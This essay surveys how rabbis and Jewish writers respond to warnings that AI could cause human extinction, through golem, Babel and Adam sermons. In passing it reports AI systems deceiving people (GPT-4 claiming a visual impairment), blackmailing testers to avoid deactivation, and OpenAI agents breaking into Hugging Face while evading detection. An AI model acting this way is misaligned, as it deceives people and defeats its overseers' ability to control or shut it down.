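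Moshe Koppel, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan, had granted the same possibility four months earlier in an essay for Mosaic, a magazine of Jewish ideas. He runs a laboratory that builds AI tools for Jewish texts and claims no rabbinic authority. Koppel writes that a superintelligent system might destroy the human race out of malice, out of indifference while it pursues its own interests, or because it misunderstands what its makers want. He says this may happen if someone lets AI run real-life systems without a human or automatic cut-off, or if AI works out how to escape its limits. He then drops the subject because "for now we ought not let the sci-fi nerds dominate this conversation".

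He considers three dangers more realistic: a chatbot that explains how to make biological weapons in a basement, mass unemployment, and the loss of purpose that unemployment brings. He thinks the loss of purpose is the most serious, and points to the drug deaths and suicides among middle-aged American men without degrees.

Koppel is cautious about superintelligence for technical reasons. Forecasts that AI would match people at all cognitive tasks within about twenty years assumed that larger neural networks would keep improving. They might instead start overfitting, matching their training examples so closely that they do badly on new ones. Computing power might also stop growing so fast. Yet he considered it safe to assume that AI would soon exceed the most skilled humans at a wide variety of mental tasks. Since he expects that and admits that such a system might escape its limits, he needs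 a better reason than "for now" to put extinction last. His list of realistic dangers also includes biological weapons, which could kill on a scale close to that of the extinction he sets aside.

### "The last generation of humans"

YUTorah's *We may be the last generation of humans* (2025), a 70-minute lecture of 26 September 2025, has the bluntest title in this literature. The full title includes the question of what we should do about it. YUTorah, Yeshiva University's online library of Torah teaching, carries talks by many individual teachers, so a lecture there is not a statement by the university.

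The title suggests extinction, but the lecture's description asks what it means to be human in the face of radical new technology, and the three pages of Talmud that it lists are about the line between humans and other beings:

- **Sanhedrin 65b** tells how the sage Rava created a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira spoke to the man, got no answer, concluded that he was the work of scholars and told him to return to his dust. The story lies behind the later golem legends.
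- **Sanhedrin 58a** discusses which sexual unions are forbidden to all the descendants of Noah. It reads the words "one flesh" in Genesis as excluding animals, with whom a human being cannot become one flesh.
- **Shabbat 151b** teaches that animals fear even a day-old baby but not a dead giant, because God promised Noah that the beasts would dread living people. It adds that a wild animal has no power over a person until the person seems to it like an animal.

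These passages fit a worry that people will merge with machines, take them as partners or lose what sets humans apart, after which the next generation might be alive but no longer quite human. None of the passages describes the death of the species, and the lecture's title probably refers to this worry instead. If so, the argument is theological and has less to do with the warnings of 2023 than the title suggests. The page from Shabbat could still bear on loss of control, because it makes human mastery over other creatures depend on what people are, so people could lose that mastery.

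### Whether a mere machine can be dangerous

According to Yeshiva University's *Living with Machines*, a notice for a forum on Jewish ethics and AI, Mois Navon was a founding engineer of Mobileye, the Israeli company that makes chips for driverless cars, and designed its main family of chips. He is also an ordained rabbi, wrote his doctorate on the moral status of AI, advises the Israeli government on regulating it, and heads a centre for AI ethics and Jewish philosophy at Bar-Ilan.

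Navon's interview with ynet, *People form an emotional bond with AI, but AI is not alive* (2026), appeared in Hebrew on 23 October, about six weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The Israeli press had covered the resignation at once, for example in Fialkov's (2026) report of 10 September, *Anthropic and OpenAI researchers warn of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control*. According to ynet's introduction, Navon does not subscribe to the horror scenarios about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, despite the dangers.

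Most of Navon's argument is about consciousness. At a closed meeting that April, Anthropic's researchers had shown him and other religious scholars patterns inside Claude, the company's AI model, that correspond to love, shame and anger, and that the researchers could turn up and down. Navon accepts the finding and calls it a functional psychology, which produces reactions without any experience behind them. In his view, Claude works by statistics and doesn't understand what it writes. He told the company that if it believes Claude is human, it is in effect employing slaves.

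This philosophical argument about what people owe to a machine doesn't settle whether the machine is dangerous. If a pattern that works like anger changes what a system does, the system's lack of feeling doesn't make the people it affects any safer. Navon seems to accept that a weapon needn't be conscious to kill, since he planned to speak at a Vatican meeting in November about weapons that AI operates without human involvement.

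The Israeli news site Zman Yisrael had set out the reply a month before the interview. Its commentary of 15 September 2026, *AI doesn't need to think like a human to wipe out humanity*, makes Abraham's point in more detail by describing the scenario that senior people in the industry fear. In this scenario, AI systems deceive their developers, copy themselves and act to prevent anyone from switching them off. They do this to finish the task they were given, without consciousness or any instinct to survive.

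Gil Student (2026) agrees that consciousness is irrelevant. In *The AI Age Is Today's Iron Age* (1 June 2026), he argues that AI is a tool and that every other conclusion follows from this. He starts with Tubal-cain, the first metalworker in Genesis. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology's *A Jewish Theological Perspective on Technology (Orthodox)* cites the verse about him as evidence that the Torah treats tools as morally neutral. Student prefers a midrash in which Tubal-cain supplies weapons to murderers, but he reaches a similar conclusion, that the tool isn't evil and people are responsible for what they do with it.

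He then compares AI with nuclear power, as a tool that can "either enhance society or destroy it". He writes that Hiroshima made that plain in an instant, while the effects of AI are only beginning to show. Destroying society is less than killing everyone, and he doesn't discuss the extinction warnings. His argument is about moral responsibility. He writes that no company or government agency may excuse itself by saying that the algorithm decided, and that any institution using AI needs people who understand its safeguards and an off switch within reach of someone with the authority to use it. In the full text, which Jewish Vues reprinted, he adds that a system nobody in authority can shut down "is not really under human authority".

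That sentence describes loss of control almost exactly, and it is hard to reconcile with his opening claim, because a hammer that nobody can put down is no longer a tool in any useful sense. Student allows that AI might one day act "with independent purpose", but answers that it would still be a human artefact, much like the golem, whose maker is responsible for it and able to destroy it. The makers of AI may well remain responsible for it, but the comparison assumes that they will also remain able to destroy it, and researchers who warn of extinction say they could lose that ability.

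### Marcus on the technology and its sellers

Marcus makes the most technical case against the warnings in his 2023 essay *The Power and Danger of Artificial Intelligence*. He is an AI researcher who was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory in 1975. Company leaders had begun to speak of a threat to human existence before he wrote the essay, and he strongly doubted that the threat existed. The essay appeared on Evolve, a site of the Reconstructionist movement, one of the smaller liberal branches of American Judaism.

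He gives three technical reasons. First, ChatGPT was far less capable than its developers wanted people to believe. Second, predictions that a single computer would outthink all of humanity by 2045 relied on computers doubling in speed about every two years, but individual machines had stopped getting faster around 2005. Third, many areas of the brain are specialised from birth, including one that recognises only human faces, whereas these predictions often assume that the brain organises itself from raw information.

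Later events have weakened this part of the essay. Developers got around the limit on single processors by linking many thousands of chips, so AI systems kept growing despite the slowdown he describes. Inborn structure in the brain shows how humans come to think, but a machine may come to think in another way. The mathematical results of 2026 make it difficult to maintain that the systems only look capable.

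Marcus also distrusted the people giving the warnings. He doubted it was a coincidence that the companies with the most at stake in these models began to talk of existential danger just as newspapers were starting to report the models' weaknesses. His suspicion was reasonable, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. But the signatories of the May 2023 statement included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who were not running AI companies, and the 2026 warning came from a man who was leaving the industry. A company's commercial motive is a reason to have someone else check its warning, but it doesn't show that the danger is unreal.

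Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely, but he evidently wants much the same rules as people who fear it. He says that researchers, himself included, have a serious conflict of interest, and he wants technologists and informed outsiders to evaluate new AI systems together in a rigorous, mandatory process. His model is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where the pioneers of gene splicing agreed to stop work until they could be nearly certain that no accidental germ would survive in the wild. He doubts that AI companies would show the same restraint, because the biologists acted before there was a market to protect.

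His moral argument is against letting machines kill without human judgement. In the 1980s he refused to help with President Reagan's missile defence programme, because AI might launch a counterattack without a human decision. He cites a question from Catholic canon law about whether a farmer may rig a crossbow to a tripwire to protect his chickens. The answer was no, because human judgement must be directly involved in the chain of events that leads to a death. He also quotes the Conservative rabbi Daniel Nevins, who wrote in a 2019 opinion for the movement's law committee that nobody may give a machine the authority to choose whom to kill.

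Nevins's opinion has more formal standing than anything else in this debate, but it is about weapons, not extinction. He has since used stronger language. A notice for his lecture, Or Zarua's *Don't Delegate Your Soul*, warns that letting machines decide and act for us can weaken human abilities and bring "catastrophic consequences for humanity". The phrase follows a sentence on autonomous weapons and could equally mean mass killing or human extinction.

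### The record of earlier alarms

Pini Dunner, an Orthodox rabbi in Beverly Hills, responded to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had written in the *Guardian* that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. On 3 December 2025, in *Wrestling with the Future*, Dunner (2025) called this claim typically overblown, but he then described a 2023 safety test that rather supports Sanders. GPT-4 encountered a puzzle of the kind websites use to block bots, and hired a human through an online marketplace to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a visual impairment. Dunner found this disturbing and warned that the barriers around such experiments might wear away sooner than people expected.

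Dunner also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety campaigner who thinks the most likely result of building a superhuman AI is that everyone on Earth dies. Dunner answers with that week's Torah reading, in which Jacob wrestles all night with a stranger who injures his hip. Jacob then receives the name Israel because he has wrestled with God and men and prevailed. He has not beaten the stranger and will always limp, but he has not given up. Dunner thinks humanity will survive AI in the same way. People also predicted disaster from the printing press, the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and they adapted. "We always prevail", he writes, and "this time will be no different".

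The historian and rabbi Jacob J. Schacter made a more careful version of the argument in the Jewish journal Sapir in 2023. He doubted that AI would end up controlling its makers. Early modern rabbis had complained that print made errors permanent, wasted time and weakened authority, and he showed that these complaints returned with the internet. He conceded that analogies may fail and that AI is partly "uncharted territory". But he wrote that the atomic bomb was too, and that after many predictions of global disaster, people had used it in war only twice in 80 years and had never used the far more powerful hydrogen bomb in war.

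Most of these precedents prove little. Nobody could have wiped out humanity with a printing press, so the failure of those alarms is not evidence about a technology that might. The evidence is also biased, because only survivors can look back over the record. Even on its last day, a species would find that it had survived every earlier threat. The story of Jacob's limp has the same problem. Jacob lived with his injury, and his descendants could remember it by not eating the sciatic nerve, but extinction would leave no descendants to remember it.

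Nuclear weapons are the one comparison of the right scale, and they support Schacter because people have had them for decades and mostly refrained from using them. People could refrain because a bomb does nothing until someone decides to launch it. If an AI system acts without waiting for a decision, its owners' restraint protects nobody, which is why Student's off switch matters so much to the analogy.

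Dunner wants engineers to work on value learning, which trains AI systems to follow human values, and on interpretability, which uncovers how they reach their decisions. Both are standard proposals from the researchers he calls doomers. This work would be unnecessary if humanity were certain to prevail, so Dunner does not really rely on fate. If humanity prevails only when people do such work, then "no different" expresses a hope, and he and Sanders disagree mostly about tone.

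### Trust in the course of the world

Pinchas Goldschmidt, president of the Conference of European Rabbis and the exiled chief rabbi of Moscow, holds the most senior office of anyone in this debate. His column *The creeping dangers of AI* seems to date from late spring or early summer 2025, because in it he expects the European Union's code of practice for AI within weeks. He ends by recommending the Hasidic masters' advice to have faith and trust, since "the course of world development is for the good", and tells humankind that it need not be afraid.

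Near the beginning, though, Goldschmidt writes that European governments are waking up to "the urgency of regulation" and that people may be sleepwalking into a future they barely understand. He doesn't say which rules on AI he wants, and the only restriction he himself asks for is a ban on smartphones in schools. Trust in God is compatible with regulation if God guides the world toward good through the laws people pass, but Goldschmidt doesn't say this explicitly.

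Goldschmidt's column is the nearest that a senior rabbi comes to a theological reason for calm, but it never mentions extinction or claims that God will not let AI destroy us. He worries that people who type a prompt will stop choosing and thinking for themselves. Some medieval philosophers held that choice is the image of God in humans, while others held that it is intellect.

David Zvi Kalman had already criticised this sort of confidence in his reply to Koppel, who trusted Jewish tradition to cope with AI as it had coped with earlier upheavals. Kalman answered that Jewish ethics had lasted because generations of leaders worked doggedly to keep it relevant, not because it was perfect to begin with. "We dare not be confident," he wrote. He was defending a tradition, not the species, but the same reasoning applies to humanity. If past survival depended on effort, it does not assure survival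 without that effort. Kalman also rejected describing AI as a god, which he called idolatrous and a convenient way for developers to avoid liability. He preferred to think of it as a child growing in power, to which its makers owe a long-term duty of care.

### Writers who accept the warning

Some Jewish writers who are not rabbis have largely accepted the danger and asked what faith could do about it. *How do we prevent the worst-case AI scenario?*, written by a student of natural-resource management and published in The Forward in 2023, proposes that AI developers should be religious, or at least think in a religious way. It argues that a developer who knew of a higher creative power would humbly resist building something that could wipe out humanity. This moral argument misidentifies what developers lack. The heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement that May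 and kept building, so they were aware of the danger. A devout engineer under the same competitive pressure could cause the same accident.

Paul Socken, a retired professor who founded the Jewish studies programme at the University of Waterloo in Canada, wrote in the Jewish Journal of Los Angeles that experts considered the chance of controlling advanced AI virtually non-existent. He seems to have misread the 2022 survey by AI Impacts, whose typical respondent put the chance of extinction or similar ruin from losing control of AI at 10%. In response to the threat, Socken appeals to covenant, the biblical idea that people are responsible for themselves and one another before God, and he wants engineers to study the humanities. He half expects this to fail, but writes that if we are powerless to stop the technology, we can still use the moment to attend to what makes us human.

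### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Most of these doubts predate the summer of 2026. In September of that year, Adelson (2026), *Anthropic CEO: "We have to slow down"*, reported on an essay in which Dario Amodei asked the industry to improve its systems more slowly so that controls could catch up. Amodei pointed to AI systems that help to improve themselves and to the swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into a major platform. He admitted that Anthropic had had comparable incidents, including the use of Claude by Iranian and Houthi actors to develop weapons. That last case is misuse by people, so it provides little evidence about whether an AI system would escape by itself.

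The break-ins damage Koppel's dismissal most. He had mentioned in brackets that AI might work out how to escape its limits but left the idea to science fiction fans, and two years later it was in the news. Dunner had reassured his readers that GPT-4's deception took place in a controlled experiment, not on the open internet, but that reassurance was out of date by the following summer. Student published his demand for an off switch about a month before the OpenAI agents' attack, which makes the demand look more urgent and his confidence in the word "tool" look less secure.

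Abraham's short answer has held up best. The agents were software that went wrong while carrying out a task, and the harm was clear without settling whether they had desires. But the incidents do not show that AI can kill everyone. The companies regained control, and escaping a test environment is far easier than defeating every human attempt to shut a system down. A rabbi can still think extinction improbable, but no longer on the grounds that AI systems stay where their makers put them.

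### Whether God would prevent it

None of the rabbis objects that God would not allow AI to end humanity, though a few popular texts come close. A columnist in The Jewish Press, writing about war, AI and the messianic age, is "putting my money on G-d", but for protection in wars between nations. In Israel365 News' *Kabbalist Says Be Optimistic About AI-Powered Weapons Destroying Everything*, a teacher of Jewish mysticism hopes that people will heed AI researchers' warnings. He promises a rescue, but only if people overcome their egoism and unite.

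A reader on Abraham's website thought humans were more likely than AI to destroy humanity. He signed himself "In Every Generation and Every Age" and asked God to "save us from their hands", adding a smiling face. Both phrases echo the Passover Haggadah, which declares that in every generation enemies rise up to destroy the Jews and God saves them. His version is a prayer for everyone, and it doesn't assume that rescue is certain.

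God's promise to Noah would be the obvious text for a stronger claim, but it is almost absent from the debate. The writer David Porush, who is not writing as a rabbi, mentions it in his essay *Noah's Ark and the Tower of Babel* (20 April 2026). He recalls that God set the rainbow in the sky as his promise never to destroy the world again. He then cites Sforno, a sixteenth-century Italian commentator, who took the sign to be a double rainbow with the colours of the second arc reversed. Sforno read it as both a promise and a warning that calamity looms if people go astray. Porush is optimistic about technology because people live longer, famines are fewer and "we're still here", not because of the covenant. He concedes that new "life-ending hazards" are a real possibility.

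Stephen Spector, a retired professor of English, uses the same story but puts humans in God's place, as makers of a clever and dangerous creature. In *Can We Train This Cute Baby Tiger* (Jewish Journal, spring 2026), the "Noah Option" is to destroy today's AI models and start again. Spector would rather first try to train AI, as God did with Abraham's descendants, because wiping it out might be an economic and political cataclysm. He takes seriously Hinton's warning that AI could kill us, and does not suggest that the rainbow rules this out.

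The wording of Genesis supports this reluctance. In chapter 8, before the covenant, God resolves never again to strike down every living thing. This is broader than the promise about floods because it doesn't mention water, but it still covers only God's own actions. Between that verse and the covenant in chapter 9, God demands a reckoning for human blood and decrees that whoever sheds it shall die, which presupposes that people will go on killing each other.

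A believer who reads the promise as protection against self-destruction must also assume that God would not let his purpose for the world fail. Isaiah offers some support for this when he says that God did not create the earth to be empty but formed it to be lived in. However, a midrash on Ecclesiastes treats humans ruining the world as a real possibility. In it, God shows Adam the trees of Eden and warns him not to ruin the world, because nobody will come after him to repair it. The Talmud also forbids a person to stand in a dangerous place and count on a miracle, in case the miracle doesn't come.

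That rule may explain why rabbis who believe in providence don't argue that it will keep people safe from AI. Porush cites a law with the same logic, Deuteronomy's requirement that anyone who builds a house put a parapet around the roof so that nobody falls and brings bloodguilt on the household. The rabbis extended this into a general duty to remove hazards. The law makes the builder responsible for a foreseeable fall, whatever he believes about God's care for the person on the roof.

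## The golem, Babel and Adam in Jewish sermons about AI

Most rabbis who preach about AI compare it to a story about a maker whose creation gets out of hand, rather than trying to estimate the risk of extinction. The usual stories are the golem, a humanlike being that a rabbi makes out of clay; the Tower of Babel; and Adam, who disobeyed the God who made him. Many of these sermons come in early autumn because Rosh Hashanah, the Jewish New Year, marks the creation of humanity. It opens ten days of self-examination that end with Yom Kippur, the Day of Atonement. Sacks (2016), a former British chief rabbi, linked the holiday to AI in *Rosh Hashanah and the Robots*, before the extinction warnings. A sermon gives one rabbi's view to one congregation and has no force in halakha.

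### The golem and its off switch

The oldest golem story, a Talmudic passage in which Rava makes a man and Rabbi Zeira returns him to dust, contains no danger. In Posen Library's scholarly translation, *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), the story comes between Rava's claim that the righteous could create a world if they wished and a note about two rabbis who made a calf every Sabbath eve and ate it. Zeira unmade the man because he didn't answer when Zeira spoke to him. A chatbot would answer, so a rabbi can't use Zeira's reason to justify unmaking one.

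Grossman (2024), a rabbinical court judge, cites a different page of the Talmud, where the word "golem" appears in an account of how God made Adam. God gathers dust, shapes it into a golem, stretches out its limbs and blows in a soul. Grossman also cites Zvi Ashkenazi, a legal authority who died in 1718 and whose ancestor Elijah, the rabbi of Chelm in Poland, had reputedly made a golem. Ashkenazi asked whether a golem could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. He decided that it could not, since Zeira would hardly have destroyed a man who was useful for a quorum. He also took Zeira's act as proof that destroying a golem is not murder. On this reasoning, Jewish law permits switching a golem off, and the only difficulty is whether its maker is able to do it.

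In most versions of the golem legend, the maker can unmake his creature. Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of texts for study, includes one in which the sage Ben Sira makes a golem by combining letters of the alphabet. When the prophet Jeremiah rebukes him, Ben Sira replies that the creature already exists and asks what he can do about it. Jeremiah tells him to run the same combinations backwards, and the golem returns to dust. People now often make Ben Sira's excuse about AI. Jeremiah's remedy is harder to apply, because nobody can reverse a model's training in a way that also removes the copies already in use.

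Preachers prefer the legend of Prague, which took its familiar form only in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. As Forester (2025) tells it, the sixteenth-century rabbi Judah Loew, known as the Maharal, shaped a protector for the city's Jews out of clay. He wrote *emet*, "truth", on its forehead and put a parchment with God's name in its mouth. At first the golem protected them, but it later turned wild and threatened the Jews as well as their enemies, and Loew took the parchment out just in time. Mosbacher (2023), in *AI, Before it was Cool*, writes that Loew removed the paper every Friday so that the golem could rest on the Sabbath, but one week he forgot. In some versions the golem then killed him. In a more hopeful one he got the paper back and laid the golem in the synagogue attic, with a secret rhyme to wake it at the end of time.

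A gentler Prague story, which Newman retells in *Inscribing the Digital Golem*, comes closer to what worries AI researchers. The Maharal's wife asks the golem to fetch water, and because she doesn't tell it when to stop, it carries bucket after bucket until the house floods. Like Bostrom's paperclip machine, the golem does exactly what it was asked, without malice, and causes a disaster. Newman, a rabbi who wrote a book on AI for clergy, concludes that people must set limits and stay present. The risks he lists are monopoly, bias and misuse, and he wants to avoid apocalyptic talk. But his remedy depends on the golem stopping when somebody tells it to, and people who fear loss of control doubt that AI would. Newman also seems not to have supervised his own column closely, because it was published with stray paragraphs that read like a chatbot's notes on how to expand his draft.

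The golem story most like an extinction warning is about Elijah of Chelm, and the High Holiday preachers leave it out. Jacob Emden heard it from his father, Ashkenazi. Elijah's golem kept growing, and Elijah began to fear that it would destroy the world. The golem scarred his face as he pulled the divine name from its forehead, and it crumbled. In a version that circulated in Germany, the falling clay crushed him. The story resembles an extinction warning because the creature's power grows unplanned, its maker notices late, and he fears for everyone, not just for his town.

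Even Elijah's golem was easier to stop than an AI system might be. There was only one of it, it was within reach of a man who knew what animated it, and it made no plans to keep itself running. *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence* (Hollander, 2026) points out that 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and took steps to avoid human detection. Developers can stop a system by cutting the power to their own computers, but only if it runs nowhere else and they are willing to do so. They may be unwilling if they expect a competitor to keep its own system running, a worry Loew did not have when he took the parchment out of his golem.

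### Babel as a machine of control

Genesis doesn't spell out what the builders of Babel did wrong. They wanted to build a city and a tower with its top in the sky, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. God confused their language and scattered them. AlHaTorah's *Deconstructing Migdal Bavel*, a survey of Jewish interpretations, groups the Netziv with commentators who think the builders broke no commandment and who read the story as a warning against centralised power. The Netziv was Naftali Tzvi Yehuda Berlin (1816–1893), head of the yeshiva at Volozhin, in present-day Belarus.

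Sefaria's *Haamek Davar on Genesis.11.4* reasons that one city could not have held everyone in the world, so the surrounding towns must have been subject to the city with the tower. The tower had to be tall enough for lookouts to see every settlement and notice anyone leaving for another land. The commentary interprets "make a name" as appointing officers to punish people who tried to leave. The rulers feared that, because people don't all think alike, a group that moved away might adopt different ideas. They sentenced anyone who departed from the common opinion to be burned, as they did Abraham.

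In April 2026 Yair Hoffman, an Orthodox rabbi in New York, applied this reading to a 13-page policy paper on superintelligence that OpenAI had just published. *The Netziv’s Warning About ChatGPT and AI’s Future* compares Babel with a world in which a few companies, governments or individuals shape what billions of people see and think. Hoffman lists dangers from the paper: lost jobs, concentrated wealth, cyber and biological attacks, systems that escape human oversight, governments that use AI to crush freedom, and harm to young people. His list doesn't include extinction. He calls the concentration of wealth precisely what the Netziv warned of. He also says that we may build something too smart to control, but cites no verse for this. Hoffman quotes the Netziv as writing a Hebrew sentence about "one authority and one way of thinking" that is not in Sefaria's text of the verse, though it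 is a fair summary.

Hoffman takes his practical advice from another story, in which Jacob hears that his brother Esau is approaching with four hundred men, and prays, sends gifts and prepares for battle. Hoffman matches OpenAI's proposals to these three responses. Public discussion of what AI should value corresponds to prayer. A fund giving every citizen a share in AI's profits corresponds to the gifts, although he suspects the fund is socialist. Plans for containing dangerous systems after their release correspond to battle. He ends with Ezekiel's watchman, who is guilty of the deaths if he sees the sword coming and doesn't sound the horn. That text suits an extinction warning better than Babel does, and five months later Coxon did more or less what Ezekiel asks of the watchman. One reader of Hoffman's article, who signed as Onlooker, made the argument from providence that the rabbis avoid,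 expressing no fear of AI because "AI doesn't run the world" and adding that everyone knows who does.

The Netziv's reading of Babel is hard to apply to fears of extinction. Spreading AI around is the obvious remedy if the danger is that a few people hold too much power, but if the danger is a system that nobody can control, it gives more people a chance to lose control of it. A worldwide moratorium would also need something like the common authority that the Netziv distrusted. Hoffman wants both dispersed power and international cooperation to contain dangerous systems, but doesn't say which should give way when they conflict. Babel also doesn't match Coxon's complaint that the companies are racing each other, since its builders cooperated smoothly.

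Max Hollander, who trained at Yeshiva University's rabbinical seminary, uses the same commentary but comes closer to discussing mass death. His *Are We Building a Tower of Babel?* quotes the Netziv's prediction, on a later verse, that rulers who finished the tower would suppress other opinions by force, leading to killing and the "violent destruction of the settlement". In this account people do the killing and use the tower only for surveillance. Hollander's longer essay, *The New Tower of Babel*, mentions misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, as a threat to humanity and his two-year-old daughter, but it ends by asking readers to decide what they want to use AI for. He finds hope in the medieval commentator Radak, who thought that the builders chose to scatter to find people they could talk to. People can likewise choose to stop using a chatbot, but that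 would not protect them from a system that somebody else has lost control of.

*The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw* (Polonetsky and Tene, 2026) offers a reading of Babel that does concern loss of control. Polonetsky and Tene are privacy specialists who hold no religious office, and they were responding to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. They use a midrash in which one builder asks for an axe, his partner hands him a shovel, and the first man attacks him in a rage. They fear that capable machines will design markets and infrastructure that people can no longer understand and therefore can't correct. They mention misaligned AI as another danger but don't elaborate.

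Rashi asks why God drowned the generation of the flood but only scattered the builders of Babel, who had rebelled against him directly. He answers that the builders were spared because they lived in friendship, while the flood generation robbed one another. The Netziv saw the builders' unity as the danger, and the one dissenter he mentions, Abraham, is condemned to the fire. In both readings God stops the work, so the story offers little guidance on how people might stop it themselves.

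### Adam and makers who are not God

Stephen Spector, who is not a rabbi, compares AI to Adam and Eve in a Jewish Journal essay whose "Noah Option" would destroy today's models and start again. The essay makes the most direct use of Genesis in this debate. In Spector's comparison, God made humans from dust, and they gained more intelligence than he intended by eating from the tree of knowledge. Humans have now made AI from sand, in their own image, and AI systems that write their own code may also gain more intelligence than their makers intended. Spector adds that both humans and AI behave badly under threat. Abraham and Isaac put their families at risk when they feared for their lives, and AI models in tests have resorted to blackmail to avoid deactivation. He warns that humans could lose control of a superintelligence and that it could become deadly.

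The comparison with Adam explains well how a maker can end up with an unpredictable creature. It can't show what happens when the creature is stronger than its maker, because Adam is never stronger than God. God expels him from Eden before he can eat from the tree of life, and later drowns nearly all of his descendants, at no risk to himself. Spector sees part of the problem. Anthropic has written rules for Claude much as God gave commandments, but God backed his with miracles, rewards and punishments, and Spector asks whether humans can do anything equivalent. He finds Hinton's proposal to make AI feel maternal towards people slightly desperate.

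### Three sermons from September 2023

By the first autumn after the warnings, American rabbis were already planning holiday sermons on AI, alongside subjects such as Israel and loneliness, according to JNS's *Rabbis to offer sermons on everything from AI to Ukraine*. But of three preachers that autumn (Herman, Ross and Mosbacher), only Herman mentioned the warnings.

In *Resilience and Courage*, Herman (2023) told Mosaic Law Congregation in Sacramento about the pause letter and the May statement, which he described as a warning of an existential threat. He added that developers were carrying on at full speed. He said safeguards must rise with the risk and recalled the people who had died that June in the *Titan* submersible. He spent only a few sentences on extinction. Most of the sermon is about resilience, and its hero is Caleb, one of the spies Moses sent into the promised land. The other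 spies were terrified, but Caleb was sure that Israel could take the land. Caleb had God's promise of that land, however, and nobody has a comparable promise about AI. In the next chapter of Numbers, the people change their minds and march in despite Moses's warning that God is not with them, and their enemies rout them.

Ross (2023) preached *This Rosh HaShanah Sermon Was Not Written By ChatGPT* at Central Synagogue in Manhattan. The sermon opens with a mock-biblical verse that a colleague had got from ChatGPT, in which machines overthrow their makers and all flesh trembles. Ross found it dark, asked the chatbot for something less ominous, and preached on the milder verse, about humanity pondering its place among its own creations. The danger he sees is the loss of human distinctiveness. Interpreters have located the divine image in reason, creativity or empathy, and AI is getting good at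 all three. Ross finds a remaining difference in the story of Eden, where Adam and Eve learn good from bad, which makes humans accountable and able to repent. He concludes that people must be the moral stewards of their machines. His example is Microsoft, which shut down its chatbot Tay and apologised. This is a good example of responsibility, although Tay was easy to shut down.

Mosbacher, at Temple Shaaray Tefila, also in Manhattan, raised the loss of control over AI but said little about it. "We've put the paper in the mouth of this golem," he said, and he didn't think anyone could really take it back out. If he was right, controls are the whole problem, yet he gave them one sentence, asking for them where necessary. He spent most of the sermon on early chatbots that passed for human by insulting people, echoing what they typed or sticking to a single topic, and urged his listeners to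 be "the most human humans" they could be. Better conversation at the synagogue's refreshments table is a worthwhile aim, but it has nothing to do with controlling AI.

### A Yom Kippur sermon, step by step

Forester gave the fullest golem sermon, at Anshe Emet Synagogue in Chicago on Yom Kippur 2025. The first part is about loss of control. It begins with Gershom Scholem, the leading scholar of Jewish mysticism, dedicating a computer at the Weizmann Institute in Israel on 17 June 1965. Scholem had named it Golem Aleph, or Golem 1. (Forester calls it the first computer made in Israel, but the institute had built one a decade earlier.) Forester then tells the Prague legend and introduces AI as Golem 2, with dangers that may be uncontrollable and unknowable.

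Forester's main text is the midrash about Adam as the first golem, a body of kneaded dust "like a toy without the batteries" until God breathed a soul into it. He compares AI to the body before that breath. It may pass for human in conversation, and he cites a test in which judges picked a chatbot as the human 73% of the time. But he argues that AI doesn't understand or care and can't be held guilty, and he quotes Nevins's legal opinion for the Conservative movement in support. With this text, the chief danger becomes that people will give up what makes them human by handing their judgement and relationships to machines.

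Forester proposes a "Torah Test" to replace the Turing test, under which people may use AI when it helps human beings flourish. Screening for cancer, editing an essay and giving speech to people who can't speak all pass. Spreading lies and rage fails, and Forester says companies and governments are doing too little to prevent it. Letting a machine replace a friend, a therapist or a rabbi also fails. He ends by hoping that people will use AI wisely, to enhance human experience without replacing it.

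The conclusion follows from the story of Adam but not from the Prague legend, in which Loew stopped the golem by taking out its parchment rather than asking which errands suited it. A model could pass the Torah Test on every task, such as screening for cancer, and still be impossible for its makers to stop. Lacking a soul doesn't make a golem safe either, and in the legend it is part of why the golem runs wild. Scholem was blunter, ending his 1965 speech by telling the golem and its creator to develop peacefully and not destroy the world, a line that Forester leaves out.

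### The High Holidays of 2025 and 2026

A week before Forester's sermon, Dorsch (2025) gave a Rosh Hashanah sermon in Georgia, *What Does it Mean to Be Human in the Era of AI?*, built around a message in which Google's Gemini called a student a burden on society and a "stain on the universe". According to press reports from 2024, the message ended by asking the student to die. Dorsch stops before that line, so his congregation heard the insult to human worth without the wish for a human death. He and Forester may simply have wanted to spare people on a holiday.

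Dorsch expects AI to surpass human cognition by 2030, but he mainly fears that people will forget they are, in the words of a Hasidic saying, children of a king. Like Ross, he cites the Talmudic debate over whether God should have created humans. The rabbis concluded that it would have been better if God had not, but that since people exist, they should examine their deeds. Both men use the debate to talk about human worth, although it could as easily open a sermon on whether humanity will survive. Dorsch assures his listeners that they are the train's conductors, not its passengers, a claim disputed by those who warn of extinction. Kehillat Beth Israel's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Wisdom* (2025), an Ottawa sermon from the following day, also turns to what it means to be human.

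The main preparatory text for the 2026 holidays, JTS's *Fear and Wonder* (2026), appeared in August, too early to address the September warnings. It is a collection of essays from the Conservative movement's seminary in New York. The seminary's chancellor, Mike Uram, put AI beside antisemitism and the war in Israel as a source of fear. In *Lessons from the Desert for an Age of AI*, Springer, a dean at the seminary, compares people frightened by AI with the Israelites in the desert, who longed for slavery in Egypt because it was at least predictable. God gave them a pillar of cloud and fire to signal the next step, but no map. Springer advises readers to choose a few tools, hold on to their values and not boycott AI, because a boycott would let others decide what becomes of it. She treats fear chiefly as a strain on the brain that a little certainty can relieve, which helps if the fear is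 exaggerated but doesn't establish whether it is.

| Preacher or essayist | Occasion | Main story or text | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross | Rosh Hashanah 2023 | Adam and Eve in Eden | Loss of human distinctiveness |
| Mosbacher | Rosh Hashanah 2023 | Golem of Prague | Loss of control briefly, then loss of distinctiveness |
| Herman | Rosh Hashanah 2023 | Caleb and the spies | Extinction, briefly |
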